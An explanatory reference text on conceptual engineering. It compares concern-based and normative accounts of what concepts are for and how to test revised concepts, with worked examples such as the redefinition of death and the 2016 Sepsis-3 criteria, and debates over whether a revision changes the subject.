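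Köhler and Veluwenkamp imagine a community whose concept of marriage excludes same-sex couples. Someone proposes to include them, and there is decisive reason to do so. But the new concept would not serve, and might even undermine, some members' concerns. No one can give these members a reason for the change based on concerns they endorse. Köhler and Veluwenkamp see no reason why the community should not revise the concept anyway.

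They therefore define functions by reasons. A concept X has the normative function of producing an effect E if and only if:

1. in a relevant range of circumstances, applying X produces E; and
2. because X produces E in those circumstances, people who use X have a normative reason to think and speak in terms of it.

A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of something. It may be moral, as when a concept leads to fairer treatment, or concern knowledge, beauty or a person's own well-being. Mere etiquette does not provide such reasons. The second clause concerns reasons for having the concept at all, not for applying it on a particular occasion.

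Köhler and Veluwenkamp hold that engineers should focus on the normative function that gives people the strongest reason to have the concept. This is normative functionalism, a name philosophers also use for an unrelated view on which rules of use give words their meaning. Other considerations still limit the design. For example, a cutler should not make a knife from toxic material, even though the knife's function is only to cut.

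The marriage example cannot prove that people have reasons independent of their concerns, because it stipulates that there is decisive reason for the revision. Someone who accepts Queloz's account could agree that the community should revise its concept, since this would serve the concerns of the couples and perhaps of most other people. This person could also keep telling the opponents that they are wrong, because, as Queloz points out, when we use our concepts we think "this is a good reason", not "this is a good reason for people like us". But this person could not say that the revised concept has authority for the opponents. Köhler and Veluwenkamp would say that the opponents have reason to adopt it but fail to see this.

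### When the two accounts agree

This disagreement may be part of an older one about reasons for action. Internalists, including Williams, hold that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it connects with her motivations. Externalists think she can have a reason to do something even if doing it serves none of them. Köhler and Veluwenkamp say if internalism is true of reasons for using concepts, their account and Queloz's will identify the same functions.

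Strictly, this requires the further assumption that people have a reason to use a concept whenever it serves one of their concerns. Internalism implies that they have no reason to use a concept that serves none of their concerns, but it doesn't imply this further assumption. Queloz accepts the assumption too, provided that people would endorse the concern on reflection and that the concept helps them serve it better than they could without it. An externalist can reject it, because she may think that some concerns are so bad that serving them gives no one any reason.

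Köhler and Veluwenkamp are externalists because they think people with perverse motives can have reasons that those motives keep them from recognizing. If a man enjoys cruelty and cares about nothing that would stop him, it seems wrong to conclude that he has no reason to stop. An internalist can answer that we may still condemn and restrain him, and that insisting he has a reason to stop adds nothing. Queloz's account does not strictly need internalism, since an externalist might have other grounds for building concepts around people's concerns, such as respect for their autonomy.

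In many cases, a judge of concepts can leave this dispute open.

| Concept and user | Does it have a concern-based function for this user? | Does it have a normative function for this user? |
|---|---|---|
| "Fire", for someone who wants to avoid burns | Yes | Yes |
| The inclusive concept of marriage, for a same-sex couple who want to marry | Yes | Yes |
| The inclusive concept, for an opponent with no concern that it serves | No | Yes, if fairness gives the opponent a reason |
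| The exclusive concept, for an opponent who on reflection wants to keep such couples out | Yes | Only if excluding them gives the opponent a good reason |

Under either definition, we still have to choose which functions deserve to be served. Some of the men who made and applied the old law on rape may have wanted husbands to escape punishment, and might still have wanted this however long they reflected. If so, shielding husbands was a concern-based function of the legal concept for them. Normative functionalism may not rule this function out either. Köhler and Veluwenkamp count a person's own well-being as a source of reasons, and the exemption for husbands protected some of these men from prison. If this gave them even a slight reason to have the concept, shielding husbands was also one of its normative functions. The harm to wives was a far stronger reason against the exemption, but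 we discover this by weighing the reasons, not by applying the definition.

### Concerns formed under oppression

Queloz considers a gay man in a violently homophobic society who wants others to see him as a "real man" because this will keep him safer. The concept of a real man helps him satisfy that concern, so it seems to have some authority for him. Queloz accepts this but says the concept also frustrates some of the man's other concerns, such as living authentically. The man may therefore conform to it when he is in danger and otherwise refuse to let it shape how he sees himself. The requirement of reflection would also exclude some concerns altogether. If his oppressors had tricked him into wanting something against his own interests, he might stop wanting it once he learned how they had done it.

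Köhler and Veluwenkamp could say much the same about this man, since staying alive is a good reason on almost any view. The accounts differ when oppression has affected people more deeply. Suppose a woman's parents taught her that a wife should obey her husband. She learns how her upbringing produced her wish to obey, considers that wish carefully, and still endorses it. On Queloz's account, a concept of wifely duty that helps her obey would then have some authority for her.

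He could reply that her reflection is not finished. She may come to notice a conflict with her other concerns, or criticism from other people may unsettle her, but we can't assume that either will happen. Queloz also sets aside the question of what may enter into critical reflection. If it includes only the facts and her other concerns, she may go on endorsing obedience. If it also includes recognizing that the arrangement is unjust, she will give up the wish. But then the test relies on the kind of reason that Köhler and Veluwenkamp put in their definition.

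They can say directly that her wish gives her little or no reason to use the concept, but they have to explain how we know this. They assume that we can generally discover reasons for using concepts by the ordinary methods of moral and philosophical inquiry. Her husband may believe he has used those methods too, and the definition of a normative function does not help us show him where he went wrong.

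In *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, Queloz instead bases a concept's authority on conceptual needs. This change alone would not exclude the woman's wish, because the wish could still be the concern that gives rise to a need.

### Groups whose concerns conflict

On Queloz's account, a concept has authority for a particular person, to the extent that it serves a concern she would endorse on reflection. Authority is relative to a person much as nearness is relative to a place. Whether a concept has authority for someone is an objective matter, but the answer can differ between groups. Two groups that prefer different concepts of liberty may therefore both understand the facts but care about different things. Queloz considers it a strength of his account that it allows for such political disagreements. He adds that people also want to communicate and cooperate, which gives them a reason to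 share concepts even when no shared concept suits all of them perfectly.

Köhler and Veluwenkamp also allow that different groups can have reason to use different concepts, but they explain this by the groups' circumstances. People in a society with racial inequality may need a concept of race to help them eliminate that inequality, while people in a society without it may have no important use for the concept. Differences in what people care about explain less, because a concern matters only if it gives someone a good reason.

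The law often cannot give each group its own concept. A registrar has to decide whether a couple can marry, and she can't apply two legal concepts of marriage at once. Even if she knows that the inclusive concept has authority for some citizens and not for others, she needs a further principle to decide which concept to apply. A concern to live together peacefully might settle the matter, if opponents of the inclusive concept share that concern and the concept serves it.

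Köhler and Veluwenkamp hold that the registrar's community should use the concept it has most reason to use. The opponents may protest that other people are forcing a concept on them. Köhler and Veluwenkamp reply by comparing concepts to taxes. A government doesn't have to justify every tax on grounds each taxpayer accepts, as long as it can justify its procedure for setting taxes. Disagreement about concepts likewise gives us reason to look for fair procedures for adopting them. Köhler and Veluwenkamp accept that it is better, when possible, to also give people a reason they can endorse. For example, a family with an agreed method for planning its weekends should still try to give everyone some other reason to go along with the result.

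The comparison works well for the legal concept of marriage, which a legislature can change by a vote, but less well for the everyday concept, which nobody has a procedure for changing. Queloz and Bieber, in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, argue that trying to remove the difficulty of getting people to adopt engineered concepts goes against the idea of liberal democratic politics. They make an exception for contexts such as professions that depend on coordinated changes to their concepts. This exception would plausibly cover the astronomers who redefined "planet", but not campaigners who want everyone to think differently about marriage.

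### The wrong kind of reason

Someone might also object that Queloz gives us the wrong kind of reason to use moral concepts. If the concept of moral rightness has authority because it serves our concerns, perhaps we will do what is right only when it is useful to us. Queloz answers that this confuses a concept with the things it applies to. We can value a concept as an instrument even if it leads us to value other things for their own sake. People who value a forest in itself may take better care of it than people who keep calculating its benefits, and humans may be better off as a result. Williams's account of truthfulness has the same structure. Queloz also points out that our concerns need not be selfish. A concern for fairness can give us a moral reason to replace one concept with another.

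These replies don't deal with Simion's example, in which excluding red deer from the concept "deer" benefits bumblebees, and therefore farmers. The revised concept would help satisfy one of the farmers' concerns, so helping bumblebees would meet all three clauses of Queloz's definition. Helping bumblebees could also count as a normative function, since a better harvest gives farmers a reason to want the revised concept. Köhler and Veluwenkamp expect there to be limits on which reasons are of the right kind, and cite Simion on this point, but don't say what the limits are.

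Since Queloz is willing to count practical benefits in favour of moral concepts, he could accept this result and say that the farmers have a reason to revise the concept, but that the damage to zoology outweighs it. This gives a sensible verdict, but for an odd reason. Most of us would say that helping bumblebees is not what the concept of a deer is for, and neither definition lets us say this about the revised concept.

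### Authority over other people

In *The New Philosopher-Kings*, Smyth objects to judging concepts only by the states of affairs they bring about, which he calls consequentialism about concepts. On this view, a concept is better the more value it produces, impartially assessed, and engineers should aim to produce concepts that are better in this sense. Smyth thinks most functional approaches lead to consequentialism, because performing a function means producing an effect. He compares concepts to hearts. Someone who refuses a mechanical heart because she wants to keep her own is not necessarily making a mistake, even if the machine would pump blood better.

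Smyth argues that people can have a similar claim to concepts that form part of their identity. The word "gay" once meant "carefree" and later became a term of abuse for homosexual men. Gay people then reclaimed it as a source of pride. Anyone who got us all to return to the original meaning would almost certainly wrong them, and he does not think benefits to other people would justify this.

He therefore proposes a condition on the engineer. She has authority to change other people's concepts only if she can truthfully relate her aims and methods to strong practical reasons that those people already have. She must be able to show most of them, if they were reflective and well informed, that they have strong reasons to endorse the change. They need not actually endorse it, and no individual has a veto. The condition applies to anyone who revises or eliminates a concept, but not to someone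 who only adds one, as Kate Manne did when she introduced "himpathy" for disproportionate sympathy with powerful men.

Smyth thinks extending the concept of marriage to same-sex couples meets the condition. He reports that in the mid-1990s nearly half of Americans who opposed same-sex marriage said they felt disgust towards gay and lesbian people, and about as many believed that homosexuality was a choice. He argues that without such distortions, most people would have strong reasons to accept the change. But he thinks Haslanger's proposal to define races by subordination or privilege does not meet the condition. The philosophers Chike Jeffers and Kathryn Belle write that being Black also involves joy, pride and a sense of belonging, and Smyth sees no prejudice or false belief in these attachments.

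Haslanger could avoid much of this objection by giving her concept a new name, as she was willing to do with "woman". People could then keep their present concept of being Black and use hers to discuss subordination. But she also hoped for a society in which no one belonged to a race in her sense, and Smyth argues that distinctively Black ways of life could not survive in a post-racial world. This part of his objection is about her political goal, so a new name would not answer it.

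Smyth exempts Queloz from the charge of consequentialism, because concern-based functions depend on what a concept's own users care about. But he notes that Queloz asks which concepts we have reason to use, not who has authority to change them. A patient may have an excellent reason to take a medicine, yet a stranger has no authority to slip it into her food. Similarly, having good reason to use a concept doesn't give someone the right to change how other people think.

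Normative functionalism leaves this gap too, but Köhler and Veluwenkamp never claim that functions are all that matters. They cite an earlier version of Smyth's argument as an example of a reason against revision that does not depend on a concept's functions. They treat it as one reason to weigh against others, whereas Smyth thinks an engineer without authority should not make the change at all. Suppose most members of the imagined community opposed same-sex marriage because of concerns that would survive any correction of their beliefs and biases. Smyth would have to say that no engineer had authority to revise their concept of marriage, but Köhler and Veluwenkamp could still say that the reasons favoured revising it.

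How often this happens depends on what counts as a bias. Smyth allows an engineer to correct for moral bias, among other distortions, and admits that it is hard to say how far such corrections can go. If every unjust attitude counts as a bias, a just revision will nearly always meet his condition, but the engineer will need to know which attitudes are unjust before she can know whether she has authority.

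### What a judge has to find out

Someone who judges a concept by its concern-based functions has to find out who will use it and what they care about. She can learn much of this from interviews, history and the way people behave. It is harder to find out which concerns they would endorse on reflection. She can tell people how a concern arose, show them how it harms other people, and see whether they still hold it, but she can't be sure they have thought about it long enough. She also has to check that people can serve the concern better with the concept than without it. She should name the groups her verdict applies to, since the concept may have authority for some and not for others.

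A normative functionalist needs the same evidence about the concept's effects. She then has to argue that some of these effects give people reason to have the concept, and decide whether there are stronger reasons against having it. What people care about can help her, because it sometimes gives them good reasons and often indicates what the good reasons are. But she can't settle the matter by asking them. In the marriage case, she has to defend the claim that excluding same-sex couples is unfair, and explain why the opponents' attachment to the old concept doesn't justify keeping it.

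A judge who is unsure whether reasons depend on motivations can carry out both inquiries. If both support the same concept, she can recommend it without deciding between the accounts; otherwise, she should say which account her verdict relies on. If a revision serves none of its opponents' concerns, she cannot persuade them by appealing to what they want. The two accounts differ on whether the opponents could still have a reason to accept it.

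## Turning a function into a test

Knowing which function a concept should serve isn't enough to grade a revision of it. "Picking out good informants," for example, doesn't specify who is looking for them or how often the concept may fail. Thomasson, in *A Pragmatic Method for Conceptual Ethics*, describes conceptual engineering as keeping a function fixed while redesigning a concept to serve it better. To keep the function fixed, the engineer needs to write a functional specification, which states the function in enough detail that nobody, including herself, can change it after seeing the results.

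The concept of death makes a good example. Thomasson (2021), in *Conceptual engineering: when do we need it? How can we do it?*, notes that we need this concept to tell us when doctors may stop treatment, and when relatives may hold a funeral and inherit. Now that machines can keep a patient breathing and surgeons can transplant organs, it has to be far more precise than it once was. A specification for its use in hospitals might read as follows, with figures that are only illustrative:

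- The users are hospital doctors who have to decide whether a patient has died.
- They need to know when they may stop treatment or remove organs for transplantation.
- They work in an intensive care unit, where a machine may be keeping the patient's lungs and heart going.
- The effect should be that doctors who examine the same patient reach the same verdict, and reach it in time to act on it.
- The alternative is the older concept, on which a person is dead once heartbeat and breathing have stopped for good.
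- The new concept passes if two doctors working separately agree in at least 99 cases out of 100, and no one they declare dead ever regains consciousness.

### What each part is for

If the specification doesn't name the users, a concept can pass because it suits the wrong people. A definition of death based on blood flow in the brain might work for a neurologist with a scanner but be useless in a rural clinic. Leaving out the circumstances causes a similar problem. The older concept of death worked well when nobody could breathe for long without a working brain, and it would still pass a test that didn't mention ventilators.

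The need is easier to overlook because the effect seems to cover it. If doctors declared people dead only when the body began to decay, they would agree almost perfectly and never make a fatal mistake. But this concept of death would be useless to them, as anyone who remembered why they want to agree would see.

Unless the engineer names a definite effect, no observation could count against the concept. "It helps doctors to treat the dying properly" is too vague, because its author can interpret almost any result as fulfilling it. The effect to name depends on why the concept needed work. Thomasson (2021) lists four occasions for conceptual engineering, each with its own criterion of success. If a concept produces paradoxes, success means resolving them. If it fails at a job it already has, or people need a concept for a new job, success means doing that job. If it serves a function that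 no concept should serve, success means that people stop making bad inferences with it. The old legal concept of rape is an example of this last case, since reformers wanted, among other things, courts to stop acquitting husbands.

Comparing a concept with an alternative prevents it from passing merely because it is better than nothing. Thomasson suggests that we find out what a range of vocabulary is for by asking what we can do with it that we couldn't do, or do as well, without it. Cappelen objects that we could do everything we do with "1" by using "2" instead, so no word would have a function on this test. Thomasson replies that "without it" means having neither the vocabulary nor any translation of it, while everything else stays the same. Similarly, an artificial heart could do the same work as a natural one, but we don't conclude that hearts do nothing for us.

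Comparing a concept with having no such concept is right for someone who wonders whether to have it at all. Which version to have is a further question, as Köhler and Veluwenkamp point out. A revised concept of death has to be better than the one doctors already use, and the fact that having no concept of death would be a disaster does not support the revision.

Finally, concepts can serve their functions to different degrees, so a test needs a pass mark. The engineer should set it before she sees the results, because otherwise she could call any improvement a success. How high to set it depends on how much harm mistakes would do. If two doctors using the same definition of death disagree about one patient in a hundred, they can call in a third, but if the definition counts someone as dead who would have woken up, removing that person's organs can't be undone.

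### Several functions at once

The concept of death serves relatives and heirs as well as doctors. When a concept has several functions, Köhler and Veluwenkamp would have the engineer design for the most important normative one and let other considerations limit the design. The designer of a knife, for example, may care about its grip, its looks and whether children can use it safely, but none of these can guide her until she knows whether the knife is for cutting bread or for stabbing. If it is for cutting bread, she has a reason to make it as sharp as possible, though safety may limit how sharp.

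A specification can use the concept's most important function as the main measure and set minimum standards for the lesser ones. But a concept that violates a moral constraint fails however well it does otherwise. For example, a definition of death that led hospitals to give up sooner on disabled patients would fail even with perfect agreement among doctors.

But the most important function won't always decide between candidates. Suppose two definitions serve the doctors equally well, but one leaves registrars unsure which date to put on the death certificate. Although the date matters much less than the doctors' decision, it should still settle the choice.

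Köhler and Veluwenkamp also admit that there may be no single most important function. Two functions may give us equally strong reasons, or there may be no fact about which reasons are stronger. They say the engineer should then design for all of the equally important functions, perhaps with one version of the concept that serves them equally well or with several versions. They leave the details aside, and neither option is straightforward. A single version can serve two functions equally well by serving both badly, so each function also needs a minimum standard. Several versions avoid the compromise, but people then have to know which one is in use. If a patient could be dead for transplantation and alive for inheritance, a lawyer would have to ask which "death" a will refers to.

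In practice, a judge will more often be unsure how two functions rank in importance than know that they tie. She is especially likely to be unsure when one function concerns knowledge and the other fairness. Köhler and Veluwenkamp assume that we can weigh such different reasons against each other, but acknowledge that this is controversial. The judge can at least grade the candidates twice, giving priority to each function in turn. If the same concept wins both times, she doesn't need to know which function matters more.

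### What else a concept makes possible

A specification describes what people should be able to do with a concept, but Marchiori (2025), in *Conceptual affordances*, argues that a judge also has to consider what else they can do with it. "Affordance" is the psychologist James Gibson's word for an action that an object makes possible for someone in a particular environment. A chair affords sitting, as its designer intended, but also standing on it to reach a shelf. Marchiori defines a conceptual affordance as an action, use or thought that a concept enables or constrains for a given user in a given context. The concept of a disorder directs people towards diagnosis and treatment in a clinic, but elsewhere it may lead them to stigmatize or exclude those it applies to.

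She doesn't want affordances to replace functions. A concept makes too many things possible for all of them to be standards for judging it, whereas its function provides a clear standard. She suggests using affordances to choose between concepts that both meet that standard. For example, "fake news" and "disinformation" can both describe the spread of false information, but "fake news" may encourage distrust and political polarization, while "disinformation" may lead people to assign blame and look to regulators or other institutions for a response.

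Her example depends on a prediction about how people respond to two expressions. We could test it by describing the same false story with each expression and asking people what should be done about it. If such predictions are often right, breaking ties seems too small a role for affordances. Suppose the best definition of death for doctors also gave insurers an excuse to stop paying for patients who might recover. We would want to count this against the definition even if every rival did slightly worse on the main function. A judge could therefore treat an affordance that is both likely and serious as a constraint, and use the others to break ties. The judge will still miss some affordances. Marchiori stresses that they change with users and contexts, and that designers can influence them but not fully control them.

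### The redefinition of sepsis

Philosophers rarely measure how well a revised concept performs, but physicians did this when they redefined sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The physicians did not call their work conceptual engineering; that is this reference's interpretation. But they replaced one concept with another, said what they wanted the new one for, and used patient records to compare the old and new criteria.

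From 1991, sepsis meant an infection plus at least two of four signs of inflammation, the SIRS criteria: an abnormal temperature, a fast heartbeat, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count. Physicians hoped to use these criteria to screen patients and to decide who could enter clinical trials, as *Immune Mechanisms Underlying Susceptibility to Endotoxin Shock in Aged Hosts* recounts. A task force of 19 specialists later found them unhelpful. Its report, *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016), points out that many hospital patients meet the criteria without ever developing an infection. The criteria also miss very ill patients. In Australia and New Zealand, one in eight patients admitted to intensive care with an infection and new organ failure had fewer than two of the signs.

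The task force defined sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". It kept this definition separate from the clinical criteria that physicians use to recognize sepsis. No test can establish for certain that a patient has sepsis, so the task force had to choose the criteria by their usefulness.

An infected patient counts as having sepsis if their Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score has risen by at least two points. SOFA gives up to four points for problems in each of six organ systems and requires laboratory tests. Outside intensive care, a physician can use a shorter score called qSOFA ("quick SOFA"), which gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Two points should prompt the physician to look for organ damage and consider more treatment. Writing a specification for each score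 shows that they serve different functions.

| | Rise in SOFA | qSOFA |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Researchers, administrators and physicians who classify cases | Staff on general wards, in emergency departments and in ambulances |
| Need | To count and compare cases in the same way everywhere | To notice which infected patients are in danger |
| Circumstances | Laboratory results are available, perhaps only later | At the bedside, without blood tests |
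| Effect | Similar patients get the same classification | Patients get further tests and treatment sooner |
| Alternative | SIRS | SIRS |
| Pass mark, in effect | Predicts death better than SIRS | Predicts death better than SIRS |

Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016) made this comparison in *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*. In the records of 1.3 million visits to 12 Pennsylvania hospitals, they identified 148,907 with a suspected infection, meaning that staff had both ordered a culture and given antibiotics. They split these visits randomly in half, used one half to construct qSOFA, and compared all the criteria on the other.

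Their main measure was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the method gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died in hospital than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Seymour and colleagues called scores from 0.6 to 0.7 poor, from 0.7 to 0.8 adequate and from 0.8 to 0.9 good. Every prediction below uses the patient's age, sex, race and chronic illnesses, and the first row shows how well those facts on their own predict death. LODS is a more complex organ score that the task force also considered.

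| Criteria | AUROC in intensive care (7,932 cases, 16% died) | AUROC elsewhere (66,522 cases, 3% died) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's background only | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| SIRS | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| SOFA | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| LODS | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| qSOFA | 0.66 | 0.81 |

In intensive care, SOFA was clearly better than SIRS and about as good as LODS. The task force preferred SOFA to LODS because it was simpler and better known. qSOFA did poorly in intensive care, probably because drugs and ventilators alter the signs it relies on. Outside intensive care, it did better than the full SOFA score. Seymour and colleagues also tested qSOFA on 706,399 records from 165 other hospitals in the United States and Germany, where its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.78.

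These results are good evidence that the new criteria predict death better than the old ones in intensive care. Outside intensive care, the size of the improvement is harder to interpret. Seymour and colleagues call SOFA's 0.79 statistically greater than SIRS's 0.76, but Singer and colleagues describe the same two figures as similar. Both descriptions are correct, because with so many patients even a small difference is unlikely to be due to chance, whether or not it is large enough to matter. Makam and Nguyen (2016) objected in a letter about the study, *Clinical Criteria to Identify Patients With Sepsis*, that differences in AUROC may have minimal clinical relevance, so they are a weak basis for calling the new scores more useful. A pass mark could have settled this in advance by stating how large an improvement would be worth having.

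SOFA is also supposed to make classification consistent, but Seymour and colleagues left this effect largely untested. They did not check whether different people would give the same patient the same score, partly because most of the individual measurements were already known to be reliable. Outside intensive care, the oxygen measure that SOFA requires was missing in 74 per cent of cases, and bilirubin, a sign of liver trouble, was missing in 62 per cent. The researchers counted missing values as normal, as is usual for such scores, so two equally ill patients could get different scores because one physician ordered more tests.

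### Predicting death and catching sepsis early

The function of qSOFA is to help staff notice danger in time, and an accurate prediction of death is only indirect evidence that it does this. Outside intensive care, qSOFA missed the 30 per cent of dying patients who had fewer than two points, while 22 per cent of survivors had two or more. These percentages imply that about eleven survivors had a high score for every patient who died with one. We can't call all of those survivors false alarms, because some may have had sepsis and recovered thanks to treatment.

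Treatment is the main reason a sign can serve one function well and the other badly. Suppose a warning sign appeared early in every case of sepsis and doctors then cured every patient. The sign would be an ideal screening tool, but it would do badly in a study that counted deaths, because the patients who had it would survive. A sign that appeared only in the last hours of life would predict death very well but come too late to help anyone.

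The study itself contains some evidence on timing. Seymour and colleagues normally used each patient's worst values from 48 hours before staff suspected an infection until 24 hours afterwards. Prediction improved when they used only the 24 hours afterwards (AUROC 0.83), as we would expect if qSOFA partly measures how far the illness has advanced. But qSOFA predicted death about as well as usual when they used only the three hours on either side of the suspicion, which suggests that it does not have to be a late sign. Neither result shows that qSOFA would alert staff sooner than SIRS or their own judgement.

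Seymour and colleagues also tested qSOFA only on patients whom staff already suspected of having an infection. They say that qSOFA alone can't separate infected patients from others, and that their data don't mean hospitals must look for infection in everyone with a high score. The task force nevertheless advised physicians to consider infection when a patient not known to have one has a high score. This may be sensible advice, but it uses qSOFA in circumstances where the study did not test it.

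To find out whether qSOFA serves its function, researchers would have to compare hospitals that use it with hospitals that use SIRS or another warning score, and see where patients are treated sooner and where fewer die. Singer and colleagues strongly encouraged prospective studies, which follow patients from the start instead of using old records. Some later research again tested how well the scores predict death. In *Prognostic Accuracy of the SOFA Score, SIRS Criteria, and qSOFA Score*, Raith, Udy and colleagues (2017) tested how well the three predict death in hospital among intensive care patients with suspected infection. This is a useful check on the first study, but an early warning is meant to get patients into intensive care, and these patients were already there.

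*Sepsis Definitions* reports that the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international body that publishes treatment guidelines, accepted the new definition in early 2017 but did not recommend qSOFA. The Campaign's 2021 guideline recommended against choosing qSOFA over SIRS or two broader early warning scores as the only screening tool. SIRS had predicted death less well than qSOFA, but it could still be preferable for screening, where missing a patient may do more harm than investigating one unnecessarily.

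### The concept and its indicator

The Campaign could accept the definition and decline to recommend qSOFA because the definition expresses a concept of sepsis, while qSOFA is an indicator, something physicians can observe to help them decide whether the concept applies. A faulty indicator doesn't refute a concept, just as a broken thermometer is no reason to give up the concept of temperature.

People easily confuse the two. Singer and colleagues warned that neither SOFA nor qSOFA was meant to define sepsis on its own. Yet *Sepsis Definitions* says that physicians detect sepsis, in the new sense, by an infection and two or more points on qSOFA, the bedside score. The task force gave that role to SOFA. Anyone who read the new definition this way would count every failure of qSOFA as a failure of the concept.

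A good indicator doesn't establish that the concept is good either. The definition requires the body's response to infection to be dysregulated, but the task force acknowledged that no current clinical measure reflects this. A simpler concept could cover any life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by infection, whatever the body's response. Physicians would apply it with the same SOFA score, and every figure in the study would be the same. So we can't use the figures to judge whether the reference to a dysregulated response improves the concept. The task force included the reference because of what biologists had learned about the illness, and we would have to judge it on that evidence, or by whether it helps researchers find treatments.

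The figures give some support to another part of the revision, the change from a concept based on inflammation to one that requires organ damage. If scores for organ damage help identify the patients in most danger, physicians have a reason to group patients this way. But the support is limited, because the task force had already decided that sepsis must be life-threatening, and then judged the candidate indicators largely by how well they predicted death. A more independent test would be whether some treatment helps patients who fit the concept but not other infected patients.

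When a revised concept gives a bad result, the fault may lie in the concept or in the indicator used to apply it. A judge can find out which by supposing that the concept's users knew all the relevant facts. If a physician missed a case of sepsis because the patient's blood pressure was still normal, knowing the full state of the patient's organs would have corrected the mistake, so the indicator was at fault. If physicians knew everything about their patients and the definition still led them to treat the wrong ones, a better score would not help, and they would need a different concept.

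## Checking that the new concept still does the old one's work

A revised concept can pass its engineer's test and still leave people worse off, because the engineer can only test for the functions she thought of. Jorem's second condition on success, (Limits), guards against this by ruling out revisions that merely change the subject or undermine the old concept's legitimate purposes.

*Conceptual engineering, truth, and efficacy* (Nado 2019) shows why engineers need some such limit. Nado imagines someone proposing that a thing has free will if and only if it is a molecule of H2O. This concept is precise and consistent, many things fall under it, and it picks out a natural kind. But nobody worried about free will would accept it as a replacement, presumably because it has too little in common with the old concept. It is hard to say what the two concepts should have in common.

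### Same concept, same topic, same function

Critics who say that a revision goes too far may mean that it changes the concept, that it changes the topic, or that it leaves people with nothing to do the old concept's work. A revision can fail by one of these standards and pass by another. When chemists gave up phlogiston for oxygen, they acquired a different concept, and Nado thinks they changed the topic too. But they could still explain why things burn, which is what they had wanted phlogiston for. If they had instead replaced "phlogiston" with "carburetor", in Nado's example, they would also have lost the ability to explain burning.

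Herman Cappelen defends conceptual engineering by appealing to topics. He points out that we often report two people as saying the same thing even though they use a word with different content. If one person says that Serena is strong compared with other tennis players, and another says she is strong compared with other celebrities, we can report that both said she is strong. Cappelen infers that people can stay on the same topic when a word's content changes.

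In *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, Belleri (2021) replies that we can't rely on such reports. Suppose a journalist is investigating whether guards tortured a prisoner. United Nations documents define torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to get information or to punish. US Department of Justice documents require pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important bodily function. The prisoner did suffer organ failure, so both sets of documents state that he was tortured. In one sense they say the same thing, but they would have contradicted each other if his organs had not failed. Belleri concludes that people can nearly always dispute whether two speakers are on the same topic.

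We could settle that dispute and still not know whether the revision was acceptable. Even if both definitions concern the same topic, a court that adopted the narrower one could not use it to convict interrogators who caused agonizing pain but no lasting injury. The narrower concept works badly for anyone who wants the law to protect prisoners.

Staying on topic also matters more in some inquiries than in others. Belleri contrasts a child who asks whether fish lay eggs with the astronomers who asked in 2006 what a planet is. The child wants an answer that uses "fish" as people already use it. The astronomers were ready to change the definition of "planet" to get a better answer, so the change is no objection to their answer. Belleri accepts that a revision can go too far even in an inquiry like theirs, if it makes the inquirers lose sight of their original question.

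### Keeping the concept by keeping its function

Some philosophers try to meet the first demand, that the concept stay the same, by meeting the third. They hold that a concept can change its content and remain the same concept as long as its function stays the same.

Haslanger uses the metre to argue for this. Scientists have fixed its length at least six times since 1798, using different devices to make the unit more stable, precise and useful. Some of the changes were tiny, but they altered which lengths count as a metre. Haslanger thinks it plausible that people had a single concept throughout, though she doesn't insist on it. She also imagines a future in which drinking water is scarce and people come to use "water" only for H2O that is fit to drink. The concept could survive this change if what matters most about it is its place among our concepts of beverages. Similarly, she says the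 concept of marriage remains the same when it extends to same-sex couples, because the wider group of couples has the place in social life that the narrower group had.

Michael Prinzing holds that a concept's function is essential to it. In *The Revisionist's Rubric* (2018), he argues that an engineer can dismiss the charge of discontinuity by showing that the old concept persists through her changes, which she can do by showing that its function persists. This test allows large changes in what a concept covers but excludes the proposal about H2O, since nobody could use that concept to do anything they now do with "free will".

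*How Not to Not Change the Subject* objects that extending marriage to same-sex couples must have changed the concept's function too. Suppose its function had always been to capture a certain intimate relationship between two people. Same-sex couples had such relationships before the law let them marry, so it seems the concept should already have covered them, but it did not. The paper concludes that the concept must have had a different function before the change. If a concept's function is essential to it, extending marriage to same-sex couples replaced the old concept with a new one.

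The argument assumes that a concept covers everything it must cover to perform its function. Haslanger can deny this, since engineers often revise a concept because what it covers doesn't suit its function. The paper's response to this reply is to ask why the concept would have excluded same-sex couples if not because of its function. Other explanations are possible, such as prejudice, or that the people who shaped the concept had only heterosexual couples in mind.

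The paper also suggests that Haslanger could avoid the problem by distinguishing a concept's proper function from its accidental ones. The proper function is what the concept does best and the reason people kept it. If excluding same-sex couples was only an accidental function, the concept of marriage could lose it and survive. But an opponent of same-sex marriage may insist that joining men and women was the proper function, and then the two sides will disagree about whether the concept survived.

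Belleri thinks this problem is general, because we can describe almost any function in more or less detail. According to Haslanger, people use the concept of a family to process information about how domestic life is organized, including who raises children and who inherits property. On this description, the function has stayed the same while people have come to count more kinds of household as families. But domestic life in the West was organized around heterosexual marriage until the late twentieth century, so one could also say that the concept's function was to track domestic life under that system, and that its function has since changed. Belleri argues that neither our use of the word nor our laws and institutions show which description is right.

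### Identifying concepts by their origin

Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye instead hold that what makes a concept the same over time is its origin, a view called originalism. In the twelfth century, people used "meat" for anything edible, and people now use it for flesh. Sainsbury and Tye think the concept is the same because it has the same origin. An originalist can say that someone who thinks "onions are meat" today has the same thought as someone who thought it in the twelfth century, though it was true then and is false now.

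An engineer who accepts originalism can change both a concept's content and its function without replacing the concept. This helps with marriage, which has legal, religious and romantic functions that may conflict. Prinzing is inclined to think that people who keep disagreeing about such functions have different concepts, whereas an originalist can say that they have one concept and disagree about how to use it. An originalist can also choose to start a new concept, as Antoine Lavoisier did with oxygen because he didn't want to build on the theory that burning things release phlogiston. The choice between revising an old concept and starting a new one then depends partly on which is more likely to persuade people.

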